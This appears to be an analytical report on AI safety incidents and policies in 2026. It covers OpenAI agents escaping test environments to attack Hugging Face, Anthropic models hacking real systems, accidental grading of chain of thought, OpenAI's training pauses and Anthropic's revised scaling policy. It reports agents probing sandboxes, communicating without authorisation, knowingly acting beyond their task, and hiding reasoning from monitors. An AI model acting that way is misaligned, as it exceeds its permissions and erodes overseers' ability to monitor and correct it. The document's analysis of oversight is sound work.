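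The models' training is the best support for his view. During May and June, agents in training runs were already using message boards and unauthorised internet access, and the research model that led the attack learned during this period. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* highlights OpenAI's finding that training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. When OpenAI reviewed old transcripts, it found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for weaknesses during one of the training runs behind the model. Serious cases of unauthorised communication had also become more common. A monitor added in July could have interrupted the attack but not undone what the model had learned in training, so delay does more harm during training than in a single test.

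OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on 20 July and ended all training and use of the research model on 25 July. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company then paused some frontier training and moved resources towards safety. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, removed the exploited service from its research environment, and required risky code to run in more isolated virtual machines. It is training models to stop or ask for clarification when a task appears impossible. It also began to define which alerts staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop or restart a run.

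Only some of these changes were switched on when OpenAI published its report, and the others were still planned. Under "Changes made", the company lists tools for halting evaluations across the whole organisation, but says it was still developing them.

### Tests that were connected to the internet

Four incidents at Anthropic began with a configuration error that connected cybersecurity tests to the internet. Anthropic had told the Claude models in the tests that they were working in a simulation, but the models broke into real systems. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic disclosed the incidents between 30 July and 9 September 2026 and examined the models' behaviour in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September.

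It judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. The false description of the test probably made matters worse, because a model that believes it is attacking a simulation has less reason to hold back. The same assumption therefore weakened both the technical barrier and the model's restraint. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, often recognised that their attack was outside the scope of their task and carried on.

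CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had done the same to three companies. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), published before the Google case was reported, states that only OpenAI's incident involved a model that escaped from a closed test. In the other incidents reported by then, someone had given the model internet access, deliberately or by mistake.

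Carelessness therefore explains more of Anthropic's case than of OpenAI's. Anthropic's staff only needed to find out whether a test machine could reach the internet, not foresee a new kind of attack. A simple script can check this by trying to contact outside addresses before the model starts. The check needs repeating because, according to OpenAI's technical report, several small and apparently unrelated changes can open a gap over days or weeks.

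The same carelessness does more damage as models improve. Suppose a company sets up 500 test environments a year and accidentally connects five of them to the internet. If a weak model has a 1 percent chance of breaking into a real system from each of those five, the company should expect one break-in every twenty years. If a stronger model has a 50 percent chance, the company should expect two or three a year. The figures are invented, but they show how a company can have a good record for years and then a run of incidents without its staff becoming any less careful.

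Such a record mostly reflects the models that the developer has tested, so it is weak evidence that the test environments are safe for stronger ones. Before it tests a stronger model, the developer has to reduce the number of faulty environments or add a second barrier that works when the first fails. This order matters even though the original fault is a human error.

The cluster of disclosures in the summer of 2026 may make the problem look more sudden than it was. Anthropic's first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, and that admission may have prompted other companies to search their own logs. Some of the apparent increase could come from closer inspection.

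### A rule against grading a model's reasoning

During RL, a grader model often reads and scores each attempt at a task. Developers who monitor a model through its chain of thought try to hide that reasoning from the grader, because low scores for reasoning that mentions cheating could train the model to cheat without mentioning it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both accidentally exposed this reasoning to graders. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader at OpenAI scored 1.5 percent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts, and the fault at Anthropic exposed the reasoning in 8 percent of RL episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

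These percentages don't show that Anthropic's error was five times as serious. It is unclear whether OpenAI's figure applies to all or only part of the model's RL training. The effect also depends on how strongly the reasoning influenced the scores and on how much training each company did, which companies treat as a commercial secret.

OpenAI discovered its error after it built a system that automatically detects this kind of training and used it to check earlier runs. By then it had released several affected models. The company investigated whether the training had made the models' reasoning less useful to monitors and concluded that a substantial effect was unlikely.

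OpenAI had three main kinds of evidence. Letting the grader see the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on its scores. A separate measure of how well monitors could use the models' reasoning stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found that this measure was unaffected. In further experiments, it deliberately let graders see reasoning and found no substantial change in the properties it examined. All but one of those experiments involved more affected samples than any released model.

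Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed. The evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have had about deploying the models. The remaining disagreement is about rare behaviour that may not show up in an average.

Suppose that a model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1 percent of the affected attempts, and the grader gives a lower score only in those cases. With 1.5 percent of attempts affected, the share of training involved is

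0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

or about one attempt in 67,000. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.) The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, so OpenAI's overall measure would hardly move.

One attempt in 67,000 is a small share, but in a frontier training run of ten trillion tokens, a size the reviewer considers possible, it would come to 150 million tokens. The reviewer argued that even a tiny fraction of such a run could exceed the training used in most research on how quickly reasoning becomes unreliable. The corrected figure makes that argument weaker, though not necessarily wrong.

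The reviewer thought it plausible but unlikely (very roughly 3 percent) that the error had suppressed signs of power-seeking or something similarly worrying. If it had, a monitor would probably still catch the model taking a harmful action, because the model would need to reason about the action to carry it out. But the company might lose an earlier warning that the model had such goals.

A reader's conclusion also depends on how much they trust OpenAI. The reviewer found the argument reasonable assuming that undisclosed details support it, but "absolutely not convincing" assuming that the company selected its evidence to reassure readers. The second assumption seems too harsh here, because OpenAI had added information to its account that answered the reviewer's most important questions. It is still the right assumption when judging a safeguard that has to work without trust in the company.

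Carelessness explains the original error well, since somebody gave a grader information it should not have had, but it explains less well why the same kind of error affected several models at two competing companies. Both companies had a practice of not showing graders the models' reasoning, but at OpenAI no automatic check enforced it until later. Large training runs use many graders, and people are unlikely to inspect each one correctly every time.

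The error also matters more now. When nobody relied on a model's written reasoning for safety, training that distorted it did little immediate harm. OpenAI has since made that reasoning one of the main things its monitors examine, so it built the monitors before it built the check that protects the reasoning from distortion. Building the check did not require knowing what the next model could do, so OpenAI could probably have built it earlier.

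The new check should make this mistake less likely, but it does not protect the reasoning completely. Redwood Research points out that developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of older ones, which could pass on a distorted way of reasoning. Rewards for a model's final answers can also change how it reasons, even if the grader never sees the reasoning. These effects may matter more than the small amount of accidental grading.

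### Safety reports that followed the release

In the two cases from 2025, the public evidence for safeguards came after the model's release. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March and published its model card, a short account of the model's abilities and safety tests, on 16 April. Google said that the March version was experimental and that the company had already tested it. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published a model card on 20 August.

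Google may have had its safeguards in place and finished all the necessary tests before March, then taken three weeks to publish the results. But the public could use the model during those weeks, before outside experts could examine the case for its safety. If the experts had then found a serious gap, their advice would have come too late to affect the release.

These launches probably reflected priorities rather than carelessness, because a company chooses its launch date and knows whether the report is ready. Google's use of the word "experimental" also shows how a company can weaken a promise to publish before release by defining "release" narrowly. The label may affect whether the promise formally applies, but it makes little difference to someone who misuses the model.

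Both companies published more promptly later that year. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and published a model card and a separate report under its Frontier Safety Framework that month. xAI also published a model card for Grok 4.1 in the month it released the model. Outsiders can check this kind of promise by comparing the release and publication dates. The lack of a monitor in OpenAI's July tests was much harder to notice, and the public learned about it because OpenAI disclosed it.

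## Pausing development until safeguards catch up

If a capability arrives before its safeguard, the developer can still stop work until the safeguard is ready. OpenAI did this several times between July and October 2026, so it is the best case for studying what a pause involves. Most of its pauses covered only part of its work, and the models that caused the concern still existed throughout.

### What a pause stops

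Pausing a training run keeps a model from becoming more capable, but a thief could still steal the copies already saved, and staff could still use them. Researchers can also keep improving their methods during the pause, so the next run may make up some of the lost time.

Pausing evaluations prevents accidents like the one that reached Hugging Face. But a company learns what its models can do by evaluating them, so a long halt leaves it knowing less about models that may still be in use. A halt also sets back safety research, which often needs the same computers and dangerous models. When OpenAI began moving paused work to more secure systems in August, it gave priority to safety and alignment research.

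Withdrawing a model from staff cuts it off from the company's code and messages, though its training can continue. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse but does not reduce any risk inside the company.

A company can also pause only the most dangerous combinations of model and tools. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. Some of it restarted under the new controls, and some needed further changes.

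### OpenAI's pauses from July to October

The table leaves out that first emergency stop. In every case listed, OpenAI decided for itself whether it had met the condition for resuming.

| What OpenAI stopped | When | What continued | Stated condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use of an unreleased long-running model | Reported in July | Further training of the same model | New safeguards, tried on replays of earlier sessions |
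| RL on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, beginning by early August | Public products | More secure research systems and wider monitoring |
| The largest planned RL run | On hold until 28 August | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment |
| Astra work below a new security standard | From 7 August, in stages | Astra work that met the standard | Meeting the standard |
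| Training, evaluation and tool use of the newest models | Late September to 1 October | Public products | Confidence in "additional safeguards" |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Announced 28 September | Sale of the earlier Astra | Meeting OpenAI's bar for safety and alignment |

The cause of the two-week RL pause is not entirely clear. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August together with the news about Astra, and Fortune (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing development once a model reached the Critical level. The company also told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". These details could easily suggest that the framework triggered the pause, but they do not establish that it did.

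The dates suggest that the break-in, rather than the framework, led to the pause. On 18 August OpenAI wrote about the two-week pause in the past tense, so it must have begun by 4 August. OpenAI did not reach its finding about Astra until the night of 6 August. In September it described the pause as following the Hugging Face incident, without mentioning the framework as a cause.

The announcement was also easy to misread because it came after the two weeks were over. ABC News reported that day that OpenAI "would pause" some training, when only the largest run and some other work were still on hold.

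### Astra, from suspicion to release

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra and was pausing any work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required this slowdown. Work that already met the requirements carried on, so Astra's development never stopped completely. Eleven days later, a significant number of training and evaluation jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

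Further tests confirmed the danger. Experts had Astra attack a web browser and an operating system that their makers had strengthened against attack, and it found unknown flaws in both and built working attacks from them. On 1 September OpenAI designated the model Critical and, in the same announcement, judged its safeguards good enough for release. Outsiders therefore learned of the confirmation two days before the release began.

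OpenAI published some of the evidence for that judgement. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest public model until then. This large improvement would not be enough alone. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of getting through within eight attempts. The release's safety therefore depended heavily on the other layers, such as classifiers and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts.

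OpenAI also built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, in which a model could try to break into the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned work. The test addresses the failure that had just occurred. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to break in during 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. The difference is large, but the announcement does not give the number of tests, so outsiders cannot tell how rare such attempts by Astra would be.

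The release on 3 September came 27 days after the first warning. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that it was gradual. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, Horne (2026) expected the model to reach paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers over the following week. OpenAI at first reserved the most advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers, so it delayed full access to the dangerous ability for longer than it delayed the model. This is a sensible way to reduce the harm from waiting.

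The largest RL run, meant for future versions of Astra, had restarted on 28 August. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs when Astra came out.

### The September halt

In late September, after an incident it considered less serious than the earlier ones, OpenAI stopped more kinds of work than it had in its two-week RL pause. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, it halted training, evaluation and all tool use by its newest generation of models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* lists internal use of the most advanced models among the activities that later resumed.

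News reports suggest different triggers for the pause. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places the decision on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites over the summer. But *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) attributes the pause to the training exercise of 20 September, in which an agent reached an outside service. The exercise is the more likely trigger, because OpenAI published a technical report on it the day it announced the pause, and its later changes to internet access address the same weakness. The disclosures about government websites may have added to the pressure.

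The length of the pause is also uncertain. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts it at 11 days, which would mean work stopped on the day of the exercise. If work stopped only when OpenAI announced the pause, it lasted six days.

The incident casts doubt on the August decision to resume. On 18 August, OpenAI had described network controls designed so that no single breach would give a model unauthorised access to the internet. The large run restarted ten days later, after OpenAI had put its new requirements in place. Another 23 days later, a configuration error let an agent out of its isolated environment. Either the exercise fell outside the new controls, which OpenAI had only begun to introduce in August, or the controls did not work as designed. The monitoring, which caught the agent quickly, had improved more than the isolation.

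Before resuming on 1 October, OpenAI barred all internet access during frontier training and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other organisations use, so the exercise also helped people outside OpenAI.

Commercial work continued during the halt. On 29 September OpenAI added information to GPT-6 Astra's safety documentation about "dots", always-on agents powered by that model. This was consistent with the announcement, which covered the development of new models, but someone who heard only that OpenAI had "paused" might have expected its agent business to slow down too.

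On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI chose not to release the model, so the two accounts differ on whether it still intended to release this version.

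### Deciding when to resume

Even a long pause can achieve little if the condition for resuming is weak. The most concrete evidence OpenAI described was the replay test for the model it withdrew from staff in July, but the company did not say in advance what share of the misbehaviour the new safeguards had to catch.

OpenAI's condition for proceeding with its largest RL run seems to have changed. On 18 August, it wanted to assess how models behaved in smaller runs, test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment first. Two weeks later, it said it had restarted the run because its new safety and security requirements were in place. The same announcement included encouraging alignment results for Astra, but OpenAI did not link them to its decision. It may have met all the August conditions and described them loosely, but outsiders can't tell because it never said what results would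 have kept the run on hold.

The condition OpenAI set in September was even vaguer. Condon quotes its promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Almost any new safeguard could satisfy this, and it is hard for anyone else to check whether OpenAI is confident.

OpenAI already had what it needed to set better conditions for resuming RL. It could have announced that RL would resume once monitors covered every affected run, a model had made no attempt to break into surrounding systems in 300 varied tests, and a new team of attacking agents had failed to escape within a fixed time. If the attackers found a flaw, the company would fix it and restart that trial with another new team. OpenAI's agents found flaws in September, which is good evidence that the exercise was a real test. But fixing those flaws does not show how many remain, so a later round in which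 agents found none would be more reassuring.

It also matters who approves a restart. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leaders normally have the final word, but none of the company's three announcements from 7 August to 1 September names the person or group that approved one. These leaders are also responsible for the company's revenue and competitive position, so they have reasons to accept weaker evidence as a pause gets longer. But they also know more about the systems than anyone else, and they would bear much of the blame for another break-in.

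Outside checks were limited. METR and Redwood Research, which had found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring earlier in the year, said in October that they had not verified the company's fixes.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no total in money or lost working time. The only figure it published, the 20 percent overhead for monitoring, comes from running models safely and would remain even if the company never paused again.

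The dates give a rough idea of the delay. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July and resumed training after the second halt on 1 October, 73 days later. The two-week RL pause and an 11-day September halt would together account for 25 of those days, about a third. If the hold on the largest run began on 20 July and the September halt also stopped it, that run was delayed by up to 50 days. The actual delay was probably shorter, because OpenAI had only planned the run and may not have been ready to start it in July.

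The progress a company loses in a pause depends on how much of its work stops, as well as for how long. If ability doubles every four months and a company stops entirely for two weeks, its models at any later date would have been about 8 percent more capable without the stop. For a 39-day stop, the difference would be about 25 percent. OpenAI lost less than this because it stopped only part of its work and could use the freed computing power for other projects. But even a small delay can be expensive if customers switch to a better model that a competitor releases in the meantime.

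OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. People using ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding agent may be able to review the action and continue, but if software calls the model directly, the task stops. The safeguards also hinder defenders. In *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026), Nick Mo, who runs the company Ridge Security Technology, says that attackers already use freely available models with their restrictions removed, so limiting legitimate customers makes matters worse.

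But if Astra was substantially better at attacks than the freely available models, releasing it without strong safeguards would have helped attackers as well.

### Whether the framework worked

The best evidence for the framework is that OpenAI restricted work on Astra, a valuable model, more than three weeks before it confirmed the Critical designation. The framework had no detailed standard for Critical safeguards, but it gave the company a reason to act before anything went wrong with Astra.

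OpenAI's earlier handling of biology was closer to its original promise. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI described the safeguards and outside testing it was preparing. A company has to pause when it has not prepared early enough, so a framework that worked as intended would rarely require a pause.

The RL pause after the Hugging Face incident is much weaker evidence. OpenAI's agents had just taken control of part of its research systems, and even a company with no interest in public safety would probably have stopped some work to find out what had happened and rebuild those systems. OpenAI believes the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. If that is right, part of the work after the incident was extending existing protections to research, which OpenAI could have begun months earlier without stopping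 anything.

Outside security experts were similarly divided, though Muncaster found that most welcomed the restrictions on Astra. John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, said that AI companies had been warning everyone else about the need for safeguards for more than a year and "didn't do it themselves". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, suggests that the company may have acted too late, since its agents had escaped from test environments at least three times in the preceding three weeks. Strand's criticism is fair for the research systems but less so for Astra, which OpenAI restricted before any reported incident involving that model.

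Some of these decisions may have had commercial motives. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales of AI for cyberdefence as a critical source of revenue, and publicity about a model whose full abilities are too dangerous for general release could help those sales. The delay to GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain this way, because OpenAI announced the delay the day before its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been especially welcome. Even so, a model that persistently oversteps its instructions is a poor product, and a company might hold it back to protect its reputation with customers.

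A company can have both safety and commercial motives for a pause, so its stated reason is little help in predicting how it will behave when those motives conflict. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work but "neither is stopping". Anthropic, which in February had softened its own promise to pause, maintained at the time that its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Two weeks later, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had paused some training too.

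On balance, the 2026 record shows that OpenAI would accept weeks of delay for safety reasons, at least when an incident or a Critical finding had put it under public scrutiny, but not that it would accept a delay of many months or one that nobody outside had noticed. The timing of its disclosures also limits how much others can check. OpenAI announced the September halt within days of the incident but did not disclose the 1 October restart until 23 October, so for three weeks anyone relying on its public statements would have thought that training was still on hold.

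## Why companies revise or abandon their promises

A company can easily promise to pause while the dangerous model is years away. By the time it has to keep the promise, the model exists, customers want it and competitors may be building something similar. Even a company that made the promise sincerely may then prefer to go ahead.

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that the best plan a government can announce today may no longer be its best choice later, even if its goals stay the same. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. One of their examples is a flood plain where the government doesn't want anyone to build. The government can announce that it will never pay for flood defences there, but once people have built houses, protecting them is better than letting them flood, so people who expect this will build anyway.

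Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can make a promise or a threat believable by giving up the ability to go back on it. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has reason to believe it will fight. A company's safety policy is a much weaker commitment, because the company can rewrite it.

### When a promise is worth keeping

A company that looks only at its own interests will keep a promise if

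d × P ≥ G

where G is what it would gain by breaking the promise, d is the chance that someone detects the breach, and P is the total cost to the company if they do. P includes lost customers and staff, a damaged reputation and any legal penalty. Suppose that breaking the promise is worth 100, in millions of dollars, and that d is 0.3. P must then be at least 100 ÷ 0.3, or about 333. The cost has to be more than three times the gain because the company expects to get away with it seven times in ten. If better access for outsiders raised d to 0.6, a P of about 167 would be enough.

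Promises can be time-inconsistent because G, the gain from breaking them, can grow. Suppose P is 200 and d is 0.3, so the expected loss from a breach is 60. When the company writes its policy, a shortcut on safety might gain it 20, so it has good reason to mean what it writes. Three years later, with a far more valuable model, the same shortcut is worth 100. P may have grown too, since a bigger company has more to lose, but perhaps not enough to keep the expected loss above the gain.

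The formula describes a breach that the company tries to hide. A company can also change its policy openly. Everyone then knows about the change, but people usually punish an announced revision less than a broken promise that they discover for themselves. Suppose a company would gain 100 by dropping a promise. If the penalty for revising it openly is 80, the company will do so, even if the penalty for a secret breach is 1,000. Heavy penalties for secret breaches therefore encourage a company to change its rules openly, but they can't stop it from changing them when the penalty for an open revision is small.

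A company can also avoid a promise without openly revising or abandoning it, by judging that its model falls below the threshold at which the promise applies. When test results are ambiguous, outsiders will find it very hard to call this a breach.

Many people at AI companies also care about safety for its own sake, which in effect lowers G. A company full of such people might keep an expensive promise even if nobody could check whether it had. But outsiders can't measure how much a company cares about safety, and its leaders may change.

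### Two companies that each wait for the other

The gain from going ahead also depends on competitors. In this example, companies A and B each have a model they cannot yet monitor safely. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for each company, counting safety as well as profit.

| | B waits | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A proceeds** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

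Suppose companies A and B would each do better to wait for oversight if the other waits, but to proceed if the other proceeds. Each can honestly promise to wait as long as the other does. But if both proceed because neither sees any sign that the other is waiting, neither has broken its promise.

The outcome depends on whether each company trusts the other to wait. If A thinks B will wait with probability *p*, waiting is worth 4*p* to A and proceeding is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Waiting is better only if *p* is more than two-thirds, so anything that lets B prove it is waiting makes it easier for A to wait. If proceeding alone were worth 5 instead of 3, A would do better to proceed however much it trusted B. The companies would then need something that changed the payoffs, such as a penalty for proceeding.

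### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic is the best-documented case of a company giving up such a promise. In October 2024, *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* introduced the policy's second version and described a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

The commitment had always had an exception. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, describe how it grew. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was likely and imminent. When Anthropic released the second version, it reaffirmed the commitment but made it much easier to set aside. Anthropic could now loosen its restrictions if another developer had passed,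 or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer implied that the company would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It also separated what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, such as maintaining its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, from what the company thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. The old policy had combined the two, and had presented security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves as Anthropic's own obligation at higher thresholds. That level of security is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard that was already running.

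Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade others to act, as in the biology case of May 2025. Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. And a single company might be unable to build the safeguards required at the highest levels. Anthropic considered defining those safeguards so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

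Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) puts more weight on competition. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but calls it likely enough to prepare for, which means Anthropic gave up its promise before the promise had forced it to stop.

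This argument is awkward because any company can make it. It works only if the company that keeps developing is more careful than those that would overtake it if it paused, and each company judges that for itself. It also depends on the length of the pause, since a developer with a six-month lead can stop for six weeks and still be ahead.

Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, appears to be the latest, and it does not restore the promise. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and the current text adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Every company is free to pause, so outsiders learn little from the clarification about when Anthropic would.

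### The defence of the change

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, had worked with METR on the original idea of such policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic in January 2025, began pushing for a rewrite the next month, and defended the new version when it came out. In his view, the value of a binding commitment depends on how well its author can predict the future, because if the author guesses wrong, the company has to work on the wrong safeguards or stop when stopping does no good.

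He also thought that the old policy had worked best when it set a goal that was hard but achievable. The requirement to stop people from tricking models into helping with weapons had led several departments to cooperate on work that would otherwise have been a low priority. But Anthropic's leaders also saw a reasonable chance of reaching, within two years, the thresholds that required security against state attackers. Karnofsky saw no way to build such security in that time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down about as much. Staff responded to this impossible target with less urgency.

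His most important argument is that the promise to stop made honest risk assessment harder. Everyone at Anthropic knew that declaring a model above one of the higher thresholds could force the company to stop, and Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were below the line or that safeguards were on track. He does not think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure. His account deserves more weight than most of what companies write about their policies, because he was describing a weakness in his own employer's risk assessments.

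Some evidence suggests that the change had the effect he wanted. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing for Anthropic's share offering on 10 November 2026, in which the company announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, roughly the point at which AI's contribution doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this judgement on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, and did not think that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold. A company that would have had to pause might well have waited for firmer evidence. But a company selling shares also has strong legal reasons to disclose such things, so the new policy may only partly explain the announcement.

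The announcement also shows what Anthropic gave up in exchange. Under the old policy, as Karnofsky understood it, crossing the highest research threshold would have meant stopping until security was far stronger. Version 3.4 instead requires Anthropic to carry out a list of safety projects and, in some circumstances, submit its risk report to outside review. Anthropic has to delay its models only if certain conditions about its competitors hold. Reporting a danger honestly is more useful than suppressing it, but the report protects people only if someone acts on it.

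Williams and Freund disliked version 3 at first, mainly because it dropped the promise to pause, but they became more positive as they studied it. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and actually pause. It could keep the promise but eventually use the exception, which would tempt the company to claim that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something else. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

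They still worried that Anthropic would face less reputational pressure. Deploying a model after promising to pause would have caused an outcry. There will probably be much less of one if the company publishes a report in which it admits the risk is unacceptable and explains why it is going ahead. They also pointed out that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic's chief executive has since moved in that direction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would include a limit on how fast AI can improve itself.

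Their most practical criticism is that Anthropic could have made more firm promises that were easy to keep, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain level. These promises have a small G in the formula. A company would rarely gain much by breaking them, so a modest penalty would be enough to make it keep them.

### Whether staff had presented the policy as binding

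Anthropic's Jared Kaplan denied that version 3 of the company's policy was a U-turn. Karnofsky had never regarded the old policy as a binding promise to pause even if other companies did not, though he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving that impression. Critics replied that Anthropic had done much more than give that impression.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* collects evidence that Anthropic employees described the company's policy as binding. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, called it an "exceedingly lazy" take to complain that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause. He quoted its statement, which he said was in big bold type on the second page, that Anthropic would pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not comply with its own safety procedures. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic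 employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Several of these conversations happened because he worried that Anthropic had already broken an earlier understanding that it would not advance the frontier of AI.

Hubinger answered that he had only meant that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, and had not claimed that they would never move. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, agreed that this comment was a poor example. But he conceded that much of the first version's text, and many statements by employees in 2023 and 2024, had presented the commitments as far more "ironclad" than they proved to be. He included himself among those who had shown poor judgement.

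This concession matters more than the argument over Hubinger's wording, because it comes from someone who supports version 3. Readers of the old policy could have found the exception, and the policy always allowed for revision. But few people will look for an exception when a company's own staff tell them that a promise is firm.

The promise also benefited Anthropic before the company had to act on it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic quoted by Mowshowitz, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the policy to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to make the case for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict rules. Thomas accepted that the policy had helped with recruitment, but less than talk of not pushing the frontier. He disputed the claim about regulation, arguing that voluntary policies were a way to test rules before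 they became law, and that it was useful to learn that precise thresholds worked badly.

The timing strengthens the complaint. According to Thomas, staff could read early discussion of something like version 3 from January 2025. That spring, Anthropic published two more versions of the old policy while some of its staff were already working on a replacement, which outsiders had no way of knowing. This does not prove bad faith, because companies discuss many changes they never make, but Anthropic could have told readers that it was reconsidering the central promise.

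Several of the harshest critics did not want Anthropic to keep its old policy. Habryka thought that it was unworkable and that abandoning it was right, and Mowshowitz thanked the company for announcing the change in advance. They still wanted Anthropic to face consequences. These positions are consistent, because if people forgive every well-justified revision, companies can revise their promises without consequences, and a company's next promise is no more reliable than a statement of its current intentions. Mowshowitz and Habryka now object when Anthropic's staff say that the company is "committed" to parts of version 3, and would prefer "intending".

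Chris Painter of METR raised a different concern in a Time interview that Mowshowitz quotes. He said that without fixed lines that can halt development, danger might increase gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

### What the Roadmap put in its place

Version 3 introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable. The company promises to grade its own progress in public, but describes the goals as "not hard commitments". One goal in the first Roadmap was to launch unconventional research projects on security. Another was to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

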